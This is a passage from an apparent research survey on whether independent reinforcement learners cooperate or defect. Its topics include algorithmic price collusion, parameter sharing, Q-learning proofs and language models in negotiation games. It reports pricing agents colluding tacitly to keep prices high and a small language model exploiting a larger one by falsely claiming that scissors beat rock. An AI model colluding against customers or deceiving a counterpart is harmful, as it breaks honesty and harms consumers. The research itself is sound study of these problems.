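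The theory seems to overstate how often coupling occurs when cooperation brings little benefit. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated the same game without requiring identical starting values and detected no coupling below g = 1.4. Coupling was also less likely when the agents had very different exploration rates. The agent that explores more discovers sooner that defecting yields a higher reward, and it exploits its partner until the partner's estimates catch up.

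This gives selfish designers a reason to choose high exploration rates, but a rate that is too high ends cooperation. Conjeaud proved that if two designers each choose the best exploration rate given the other's choice, both still earn more than they would from mutual defection. In the simulations, the designers usually chose higher rates than would have maximized their joint profit. Average rewards also fell as the number of players increased.

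### Updating the value of every action

Spontaneous coupling requires an agent to update some values much faster than others. Suppose that after each round an agent could also work out what its other action would have earned, and updated both values at the same speed. In the investment game, defecting would earn 0.2 points more than cooperating every round, whatever the partner did. The value of defecting would rise above the value of cooperating and stay there. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in any game where every player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do, a learner with equal update speeds will come to prefer its dominant action.

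Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, tested the same idea in a pricing game. In their terms, an agent that updates asynchronously revises only the value of the price it charged, while one that updates synchronously revises the values of all prices. Two sellers offered identical products that cost 2 to make, and customers bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. The agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Their initial values were all too high, which led them to try many prices.

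| Updating method | Median final price | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 8.34 | 5.06–10 |
| Synchronous | 2.13 | 2.13 in every run |
| Partial, using only the fact that higher prices reduce sales | 2.13 | 2.03–3.84 |

In one asynchronous run, both sellers settled on 8.89 and split the customers, earning about 3.45 each. Either could have nearly doubled its profit by charging 10 cents less and taking the whole market. But an agent that tries a price while its rival is undercutting it learns a low value for that price, and keeps that value until it tries the price again. Once both agents earn more at a shared price than they expect from any other, neither has a reason to try a different one.

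The partial method is the most realistic of the three because it requires no detailed knowledge of demand or of the rival's price. An agent that sells little at one price can infer that it would not have sold more at a higher one. This inference alone removed most of the excess.

Synchronous updating lowers prices less when agents remember past prices and value future profit. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that prices in this case stayed above the competitive level, though well below those from asynchronous updating. We would expect this if some agents had learned to punish undercutting, since a seller that correctly estimates the profit from a price cut may still avoid it if rivals would respond with a price war. In the same study, random exploration did little to lower prices. When there were five sellers and they gave no weight to future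 profit, asynchronous learners rarely settled above competitive prices.

### Changing prices at different times

In all these experiments, the sellers choose their prices at the same time. Real sellers may change prices whenever their stock runs low or a rival changes its price. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied the probability that the two sellers change their prices at the same time.

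Agents without memory hardly colluded when they changed prices at independent times. When one returned to a high price, the other was still charging a low one, so the first lost its customers and abandoned the high price. To check this explanation, the researchers first had two agents, each with two available prices, change prices simultaneously for 100,000 rounds, and the agents went through the usual cycles. When the researchers then switched the pair to independent timing, the agents failed to return to high prices together, their Q-values fell, and they ended up charging low prices most of the time.

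For agents with memory, the effect of timing depended on what they could see. If they saw only the rival's average price since their own last change, collusion was weak unless they often changed prices at the same time. Collusion remained strong when they saw the rival's current price, even if they never changed prices at the same time. An agent that can see a price cut can respond to it on its next turn. There were only ten runs at each setting, but the difference between the two kinds of information was large.

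### A real strategy or poor learning?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers are a clear case of spurious collusion, since a seller could have nearly doubled its profit by cutting its price and nobody would have punished it. The dispute is mainly about agents with memory.

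The agents' reaction to a forced price cut is the best-known evidence that their collusion is genuine, but critics have questioned what it shows. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the test and also forced one agent to raise its price, and the reaction was only slightly different. Conjeaud and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Q-learners also cut their prices in response to price increases, even when they had learned to charge less than the competitive price. A seller has no reason to punish a rival for charging more, so some of what looks like punishment may be a general reaction to unfamiliar prices.

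However, a reaction that isn't aimed at price cuts can still deter them. If any price change leads to a few rounds of low prices, a seller that cuts its price will end up worse off. A better test is to hold one agent's strategy fixed and check whether a rival optimized against it, by training or calculation, would earn more than the original partner. Calvano and colleagues calculated this and found that in about half of the pairs in their main experiment, both agents were already choosing the best possible prices against each other. Across all pairs, the average loss from not choosing the best prices was only 0.2%.

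Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reached the opposite conclusion after examining trained agents with learning switched off. They found that high prices were robust but punishments deterred only a deviation that no profit-maximising rival would choose. In their account, collusion survives because the agents never try profitable deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny losses that Calvano and colleagues calculated, so the result may depend on how the agents were trained or which deviations researchers examine.

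Both studies also paired agents that had trained with different partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that coordination fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues found a similar drop in profit gain, from 85% to about 20%. When those agents continued learning, they recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time. The agents had therefore learned to collude with a particular partner rather than with sellers in general. Two sellers who both punish undercutting may still misread each other if they are used to different prices, so failing to collude with a new partner does not make their strategies spurious.

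Without memory of past prices, Calvano and colleagues' agents priced almost competitively, which supports their view that the original collusion depended on strategies that respond to those prices. But Asker and colleagues found that a significant part of the excess remained in their setting when agents could not respond to past prices. The agents in the two studies explored differently, and the long period of random exploration in Calvano and colleagues' study probably gave memoryless agents more chances to discover undercutting.

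A more accurate learner should abandon spurious collusion once it discovers that cutting its price is profitable, but it would have no reason to abandon a collusive strategy that is already the best response to its partner's. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work in which more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding, which is some evidence that better algorithms compete.

### Deep learners and real markets

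Agents that use neural networks instead of tables of values can also collude. Conjeaud reports that deep Q-networks in a 2021 study produced results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues but learned faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), deep reinforcement learners reached a cooperative outcome in some runs within about 50,000 rounds. If sellers changed prices every hour, 50,000 rounds would take almost six years, while the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' agents needed would take 97 years.

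A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulation first, but the collusion may not continue in a real market. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which collusion broke down when agents left their training environment.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive but indirect. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research that linked algorithmic pricing to higher profit margins at German petrol stations, but higher margins do not show how the algorithms learned, or whether they learned from rivals' responses at all. The 2025 survey also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

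Petrol prices also offer a rough comparison for the results on timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies link this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made prices public without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The two markets differ in many other ways, and people probably set many of the Australian prices, so this comparison is weak evidence about learning algorithms.

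### Why pricing is easier than cleaning a river

Pricing agents can cooperate with a single action, charging a high price, whereas agents in Cleanup need a long series of actions to clean the river. Charging a high price takes no more skill than charging a low one, and agents that pick prices at random already charge more than the competitive price on average.

Pricing agents also face the same few situations over and over. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, random exploration alone led each agent to try every price in every state about 20 times. Gridworld agents may train for hundreds of millions of steps, but they rarely see exactly the same scene twice, and an action's result depends on every agent's position. This makes it harder for them to learn that a particular action leads to retaliation.

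Finally, most of these markets have two sellers that meet in every round and see each other's prices. If one undercuts, the other observes it immediately, and only one rival could have done it. Gridworld groups are often larger, and their members see less of what the others do. In the pricing experiments, adding sellers weakened collusion.

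## Parameter sharing as a hidden source of cooperation

Calvano and colleagues gave each pricing agent its own table of values. In many other experiments described as independent learning, all agents use the same neural network or table, which is called parameter sharing. Each agent's behaviour then depends on every agent's experience, so the agents are not strictly independent learners. In some experiments, parameter sharing makes them more likely to cooperate.

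### Sharing a network and sharing a reward

Agents can share a network, a reward or both. The last column of the table gives the slope of an agent's training reward with respect to its probability of cooperating, in the running example without memory. A negative slope favours defection.

| Arrangement | Networks | Reward that trains an agent's action | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | One per agent | Its own | −1 |
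| Shared weights, separate rewards | One for all | Its own | −1 |
| Shared reward | One per agent or one for all | The sum of both rewards | +2 |

Researchers adopted parameter sharing mainly for tasks in which agents have a common goal. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to work by Tan in 1993. Sharing can help a great deal in such tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that on one hard StarCraft combat map, agents with a shared network won 88% of games and agents with separate networks won 11%, while on an easy map both won nearly all of them. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found higher average returns with sharing everywhere except in simple matrix games, although the averages did not differ significantly. The benefit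 was larger when rewards were rare, probably because a shared network learns from every agent's experience.

A reader can't reliably tell from the word "independent" whether a paper's agents share a network. In the StarCraft study, each "MAPPO-Ind" agent has its own network. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the main results for "Independent PPO" come from agents that share one network. Guo and colleagues state this, and their code has separate settings for sharing weights and sharing rewards, but a reader who sees only the algorithm's name could easily assume separate networks.

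### Why shared weights leave the selfish gradient intact

In the usual policy-gradient implementation, a shared network adds up one update per agent:

A₁ ∇log π(a₁) + A₂ ∇log π(a₂)

Here aᵢ is agent i's action, π(aᵢ) is the probability the network assigned to that action, and Aᵢ is agent i's advantage, calculated from its own reward. Each advantage multiplies only that agent's own action. In the running example, both terms therefore favour defection with a slope of −1, as they would in two separate networks.

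If both agents cooperate with the same probability p, each earns an average of 1 + 2p points, so the shared policy's return rises with p. The update would favor cooperation if it also credited agent 1's reward to agent 2's action, and vice versa, because this would add the +3 points that each agent's cooperation gives the other. The usual implementation omits this term even though the same weights produce both actions.

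Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) test this directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Their equations give each agent its own policy, but in the experiments one language model played against itself. They trained it with a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average return from other games with the same random setup. With separate rewards, models from several families started above the mutual-defection payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then drifted down to it. The average reward still ended at 1.0 when the model occasionally played against older copies of itself.

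In the negotiation game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, and the two exchange messages before making their demands. If both always demand everything, they split the coins and average 27.5 points a round. If the player with the winning hand always takes all the coins, the average is 50, provided that the players win equally often. Models trained on separate rewards told each other their hands honestly but then demanded every coin, and averaged 27.5. Models trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9. One model played both sides in each case, so the difference came from the reward.

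Sharing can still change the outcome of policy-gradient learning when a game has unequal equilibria. In the version of Chicken with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, two separate agents without memory normally end with one defecting and the other cooperating, for an average of 2.5 points per agent. A shared network that receives the same input for both agents cannot give them different roles, so it settles at a cooperation probability of 1/2, where each agent averages 2 points. Agents can take different roles if they see different surroundings, as in Cleanup, or if the network also receives each agent's identity number.

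### How one table synchronises value estimates

Sharing has a stronger effect on value-based learning because a Q-learner acts on estimates that may be out of date. Suppose two agents in the running example share one table, have no memory, never explore, and ignore future rewards. The table's value is 2.5 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so both agents defect and earn 1 each. Once this lowers the value of defecting below 2, both switch to cooperating in the same round. They then earn 3 each, which raises the value of cooperating, so they never switch back.

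These agents compare only joint cooperation with joint defection, so they never find out that a lone defector earns 4 or that a lone cooperator earns 0. With separate tables and different starting values, one agent would probably switch to cooperation first, earn 0 and have good reason to return to defection.

Exploration causes lone defections again, so the agents go through the same cycle that spontaneous coupling produces in separate learners. With a shared table, however, both agents' preferences always change at the same time.

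### A proof for two players with one table

Bertrand and colleagues analysed the same mechanism for agents that remember only the last round in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players choose their actions from a single Q-table, and only the first player's experience updates it. Each player sees the last round from its own perspective, so they look up the same entry after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but different entries when one cooperated and the other defected.

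The experiments used the payoffs of the investment game with growth factor g = 1.8 (R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2) and a discount factor γ of 0.6. The players begin after a round of mutual defection, and the table at first recommends defecting in every state. For the version without exploration, the theorem requires these initial values:

- Cooperating after mutual defection must be worth more than P/(1 − γ) = 5, the value of permanent mutual defection. It must be worth less than (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) = 6.5, the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.
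- Cooperating after mutual cooperation must be worth more than 6.5 but less than R/(1 − γ) = 9, the value of permanent mutual cooperation. It must also be worth more than the initial value of defecting after mutual defection.

The players then go through three rules, all of which defect after an unequal round. The intermediate rule, lose-shift, cooperates only after mutual defection.

| Rule | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | What happens to the values |
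|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5 |
| Lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises towards 9 |

For example, suppose that after mutual defection the table's values are 7.5 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and that after mutual cooperation they are 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating. At a learning rate of 0.1, the players defect for 23 rounds, until the value of defecting after mutual defection drops below 6. They then play lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. After four such rounds, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation has fallen from 8.5 to just below 8, and from then on they always cooperate.

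The initial values have to be optimistic because, without exploration, an agent tries cooperating only if cooperation has a higher estimated value than its current behaviour. The upper limit of 9 matters because an estimate for mutual cooperation above what it can really earn would fall as the players cooperated, and they might then return to defection. T and S do not appear in these conditions because, without exploration, neither player ever receives those payoffs.

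The version with exploration requires a small enough learning rate and an exploration rate low enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. The players then reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. Lose-shift players cooperate in only every other round, so this result doesn't guarantee steady cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were small. It never emerged at an exploration rate of 0.4, where players took the lower-valued action 20% of the time.

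Designers can directly set the initial values in a table, but not those in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a period of random play. At these payoffs, random play gives values of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. These values do not meet all the theorem's conditions, but at a learning rate of 0.1 they still lead to win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds without exploration.

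They tried this approach with a small deep Q-network, which first played against a random partner and then against itself while exploration declined. In all five runs shown, it moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training iterations. Unlike in the proof, the network first began to cooperate after some unequal rounds. The paper gives a discount factor of 0.6 for all its experiments, but its list of settings for the deep network gives 0.8.

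The payoffs also favored cooperation. A lone defector gains only 0.2 points, while each player loses 1.6 in a round of mutual defection. Under Meylahn and Schäfer's stability rule, win-stay, lose-shift has a margin of 0.76 in this game, compared with 0.2 for always defect, so separate learners might well cooperate too. The network's cooperation is therefore not evidence that parameter sharing was necessary.

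### What happens with separate learners

The proof assumes self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. Without exploration, two separate tables with identical initial values would behave exactly like one, because both players would have the same experiences. Exploration makes separate tables diverge, and the proof does not cover that case.

Separate learners can still reach the same strategy, and almost all of Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs did at some settings. But when their agents updated after every round, they needed about a million rounds, whereas Bertrand and colleagues' simulations lasted 2,000. The payoffs and starting values also differed, so parameter sharing may explain only part of the difference in rounds.

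Few experiments directly compare shared and separate networks in a social dilemma. In the clearest comparison for policy gradients, by Guo and colleagues, agents learned almost identically with either design, as the gradient calculation predicts.

Agents trained with value-based learning seem to cooperate more when they share parameters. In Weng and Lee's experiment, agents divided among ten separate networks cooperated far less at baseline than agents sharing one network. However, each of the ten networks learned from only a tenth of the agents, so the amount of experience may explain some of the difference. No published benchmark appears to compare one deep Q-network for all agents with one per agent in Cleanup or Harvest.

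### Meeting a partner from another run

Cooperation between copies may break down when one of them is paired with a separately trained partner. Suppose an agent has learned win-stay, lose-shift in self-play and then stops learning. In the running example, it earns 3 points a round against its copy. Against a constant defector, it cooperates after every round of mutual defection, so its payoff alternates between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2.5.

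Piche and colleagues found a similar drop in Trust-and-Split. Models trained on summed rewards averaged 49.9 points with their own copies but only 17.5 against models trained separately on their own rewards, which earned 50.6. The cooperators would have done better by demanding every coin, since two greedy players get 27.5 each. They probably had little reason to learn to guard against greed, because their training partner was always a copy that valued both players' rewards.

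Cooperation held up better when the agent had learned to retaliate. Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, the method that takes the partner's advantages into account. These models averaged 41.6 points with copies of themselves and 26.2 against the greedy models, which is close to the payoff for mutual greed. When a new selfish learner trained against a fixed copy of such a model, it learned to cooperate.

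Agents with separate networks may also fail to cooperate with partners they did not train with. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents lost most of their collusive profit when paired with agents from other runs. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a related problem in groups whose members all give the same weight to one another's rewards. Some of these agents took on the work that benefits the group and kept doing it even when the group's membership changed radically. Groups with varied preferences learned policies that generalised better.

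### Making a claim of independence checkable

Readers can tell how independent the agents were only if a paper reports:

- how many policy networks, critics or value tables the agents used, and whether they started from the same values;
- whose experience trained each network, including any shared replay buffer;
- whose reward trained each agent's actions;
- whether a shared network received an identity number for each agent.

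If the agents shared a network, the researchers should repeat the main experiment with separately initialised networks and the same amount of experience per network. They should also pair trained agents with partners from other runs, including selfish ones, and report each side's reward separately, because an average would hide exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the cooperators and the greedy models averaged about 34 points between them, more than two greedy models earn together.

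## Is defection a learning failure or correct individual reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether mutual defection among selfish learners is a failure and, if so, what kind. Some think the agents correctly solved the problem they were given. Others think the agents missed a better solution, or that they could not find it because they treat other learners as part of the environment. The first diagnosis suggests changing the rewards, the second changing the training, and the third changing how agents reason about one another.

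### Three diagnoses

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* calls defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma "individually rational". It argues that refinements to actor-critic learning, such as better baselines or a critic that sees every agent, do not solve the problem because each agent still maximises only its own return. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* also attributes the problem to the objective. It subtracts penalties from an agent's payoff for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. It notes that a cartel can be a Nash equilibrium, so agents that are better at finding equilibria may not behave any better.

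On the second view, the agents have failed even to maximize their own returns. If one equilibrium gives each agent 1 point a round and another gives each of them 3, agents that reach the first earn less individually as well as in total. Piche and colleagues write that reinforcement learning tends to converge to "poor equilibria", and Weis and colleagues list equilibrium selection and non-stationarity as the two main obstacles for independent learners. Hughes and colleagues write that agents must coordinate as a group to avoid "socially deficient equilibria".

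On the third view, the independence assumption is at fault. Leibo and colleagues call this assumption "a particular kind of bounded rationality", but they did not consider it a mistake in their own work. They aimed to describe what happens when agents follow a given learning rule, and for that purpose they regard non-stationarity as "a feature, not a bug".

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider defection a mistake. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning uses past data to improve a policy, even though other learners will behave differently in future. They also object that such an agent treats itself as separate from the world, so it ignores that others are trying to predict it and that similar agents tend to make similar choices.

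### Four tests

Four tests help to tell these diagnoses apart.

| Test | Suggests correct reasoning | Suggests a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the other agents and train a new selfish agent against them | The new agent also defects | The new agent cooperates and earns more |
| Give one agent the whole environment | It does well, so the conflict with others matters | It still does badly |
| Start the agents at a reciprocal strategy | They go back to defecting | They keep cooperating |
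| Check whether the same partners meet again and can respond to past behaviour | They cannot | They can |

The freezing test has a formal counterpart. The survey *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learning algorithm rational if it settles on a best response once the other agents have stopped changing. The survey applies this definition to agents whose learned valuations feed into a mechanism that chooses everyone's actions, but the same idea works for policies.

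Another standard in the survey is "no regret", which requires an agent to do almost as well as the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. If the comparison takes the partner's moves as given, an agent must defect to meet this standard in the running example, because defecting would have earned one more point in every round. An agent that cooperates steadily with a reciprocal partner then has a regret of one point a round, although it earns 3 points a round and would soon earn less by defecting. A learner can meet this common definition of good learning and still do badly, because the definition doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted.

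### When agents meet only once

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, defection is the best response to any fixed partner policy, and the learners could not have found a better equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues raise the remaining objection, which concerns what counts as rational.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of an agent, standard game theory recommends defection because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent chooses it. A copy that decides to cooperate has good evidence that the other will too. In the running example, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 4 − 3p, so cooperation is better when p is above 2/3.

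This argument is of little help to agents that trained separately. Two such agents may each defect 99% of the time, and so nearly always make the same choice, but that does not mean one would cooperate if the other did. The theory also makes the demanding assumption that each agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world, including the agent itself.

Agents can also be in a one-shot situation that doesn't look like one. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish agents on 40,000 games of Coins, but each agent saw only the current board, which does not show who took whose coins earlier. They point out that cooperation cannot be sustained in this game without memory. An agent that takes every coin is therefore responding correctly to a partner that cannot react to its past moves, even if the two have met many times in training.

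A known last round could also justify defection, but Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, so the known last round probably does not explain why their language models defected.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Two patient agents that always defect also pass the freezing test. At γ = 0.96, an agent can earn at most 25 discounted points against a constant defector, by always defecting itself. But if the frozen partner played win-stay, lose-shift, the agent would earn 75 points by cooperating and about 63 by always defecting.

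In either equilibrium, the agents are thus responding correctly to each other, although one equilibrium is worth three times as much to both. Holding the partner's policy fixed can show that an agent is responding poorly, but it can't show that the pair has settled on the worse equilibrium. It can also reveal mistaken cooperation, such as the high prices set by Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers.

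An agent cannot escape mutual defection alone if its partner never changes, but it may be able to if the partner is learning. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, both earned more than two naive learners did. Always defecting is therefore not a selfish agent's best strategy over the whole course of learning, even though it is the best response to a partner that currently always defects. This supports the criticism of the independence assumption, because a naive learner does not account for its influence on what its partner learns.

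The effect of starting agents at a reciprocal strategy depends on how they learn. Q-learners with one round of memory can stay at win-stay, lose-shift if they are patient enough and explore little. Cooperation is less stable among the gradient learners that Wolfe and Plotkin studied. Their cooperative end point is a form of generous tit-for-tat that nearly always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with a probability of about 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. In the running example, this probability is 2/3. Against this strategy, an agent loses exactly as much by cooperating as it later gains in return, so it has no incentive to cooperate more or less.

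If every agent playing generous tit-for-tat becomes slightly more forgiving, each loses more by cooperating than it gains in return. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal learning rates never returns to generous tit-for-tat after this change, and in their simulations it ended in constant defection. They also ran 500 simulations each for populations with equal and varied learning rates, moving a random share of the agents away from the strategy in random directions. No agent in the equal-rate populations went back to reliably reciprocating cooperation, whereas every agent in the varied-rate populations did. Random noise in the updates also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. Whether agents with the same selfish goal return to cooperation can therefore depend on the group they learn in.

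The language models that Piche and colleagues trained began with rewards above the mutual-defection payoff and then lost them. If the models initially cooperated regardless of what their partner did, defection was the best response from the beginning, and the decline in their rewards does not show that reciprocity is unstable.

### A reciprocal agent for Coins and Pong

It could be that cooperation is individually worthwhile only in simple games. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this by building an agent that brings tit-for-tat to games where no single action counts as cooperation. It works as follows:

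1. Before play, the designers train two sets of policies by self-play. A cooperative set maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish set maximises each player's own.
2. The agent starts with its cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the game with and without that departure and estimates how much the partner gained.
3. It adds up these gains. Once they pass a threshold, it switches to its selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
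4. It then returns to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, without noise or estimation errors, a partner does best by cooperating whenever this agent does, provided that permanently losing cooperation would reduce the partner's payoff enough. In the running example, this requires 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, or γ > 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

The table shows average points per game in Coins for the player named on the left.

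| | Partner always cooperates | Partner is selfish | Partner reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Reciprocates | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A selfish player earns half as much as a cooperator against a reciprocal partner. But selfishness is still the best of the three strategies against a selfish partner, so reciprocity adds a good outcome without removing the bad one, mutual selfishness. The reciprocal agent loses 14 points to a selfish partner because it offers to cooperate again after each punishment.

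Its design also depends on judging a partner by what the partner gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of grim trigger that instead treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as defection. Two such agents earned 2 points each, no more than selfish ones, because players can cooperate in many slightly different ways and the agents counted those differences as defection.

The researchers then ran the freezing test by fixing one player's policy in Coins and training a new selfish learner against it. The learner exploited a partner that always cooperated. It also learned to take every coin when its partner was selfish, but much more slowly because that partner reached the coins first. It learned to cooperate with the reciprocal agent, and both players earned more. Selfish deep learners can thus learn to cooperate in this game when their partner makes it worthwhile.

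The results in Pong are weaker. The researchers changed the rewards so that the scorer gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. Two reciprocal agents lost an average of 2 points each, compared with 7 for two selfish ones. The paper reports that a partner gained 2.5 points by cooperating with the reciprocal agent instead of being selfish, but in its full results the partner scores −4 either way. The researchers could not complete the freezing test in Pong because their learning algorithm was unstable at the discount factor the test required.

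Both games also have only two players, and the designers need both players' rewards during training and a way to simulate the game during play. More importantly, the designers built in the reciprocity, so the experiments show that cooperation can be individually stable in a complex game, but not that two selfish learners would discover it.

Piche and colleagues later ran the same test with language models in the negotiation game Trust-and-Split. A small model trained on its own reward learned to exploit a frozen copy of a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed the coins by telling the larger model that scissors beat rock. In the same test, models trained with Advantage Alignment drew a selfish learner into cooperation. They punished greedy demands and later forgave them. The training method is still unreliable, since two of eight runs with Advantage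 Alignment ended in greedy play.

### Is total collapse rational in Cleanup?

In the version of Cleanup by Hughes and colleagues, everyone earns nothing if nobody cleans, so a lone agent does better by cleaning, walking back to the field and eating a single apple. A delayed apple is worth more than nothing at any discount factor above zero, so impatience cannot justify free-riding here. Cleaning can be a loss when an agent has to give up apples to do it, but there are no apples to give up when nobody cleans.

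The evidence suggests that cleaning alone leaves an agent better off than universal defection in some versions of Cleanup. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) interprets the Schelling diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest as showing that even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects. When people played Cleanup in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), lone cooperators averaged 150 points, while members of groups in which everyone defected averaged 110. People chose how much to clean, so the lone cooperators may also have been better players, but the result gives no sign that cleaning alone made them worse off.

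Where one cleaner is enough, selfish agents would be expected to do some cleaning, though less than would be best for the group. Wei and colleagues trained two-agent groups that behaved this way, with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding. If every agent in such a game stops cleaning, at least one of them has failed to maximise its own return.

The answer changes when one cleaner is not enough, as in Guo and colleagues' version. If the other six agents never clean, free-riding is a best response, but so is cleaning. Guo and colleagues measured the threshold of three cleaners with policies trained in cooperative groups, so an agent trained to clean alone might do better. Researchers could test this by training a new agent alongside six free-riders whose policies are frozen.

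A low score can also combine both kinds of loss. In the simplified seven-agent Cleanup described earlier, the field produces 680 apples if everyone cleans, 300 at the equilibrium with three cleaners, and none if nobody cleans. A group that ends with nothing has lost 380 apples to the conflict between individual and group interests, and the other 300 because it failed to reach an equilibrium that would have made every agent better off.

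Removing the other learners helps separate these causes in other games. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably on a small Harvest map, which suggests that competition is a large part of why groups deplete the apples. But in the grid-based Stag Hunt with a randomly moving stag, one policy that controlled both hunters still learned to gather plants instead of hunting the stag, so this failure can occur without a conflict of interest.

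Reciprocity could help when an agent cleaning alone achieves nothing. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) put one agent, called the innovator, in Cleanup with several imitators designed to match how much others contributed. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators followed. An agent with such partners can bring enough others to the river for apples to grow by deciding to clean, which it can't do among selfish learners that ignore one another's contributions.
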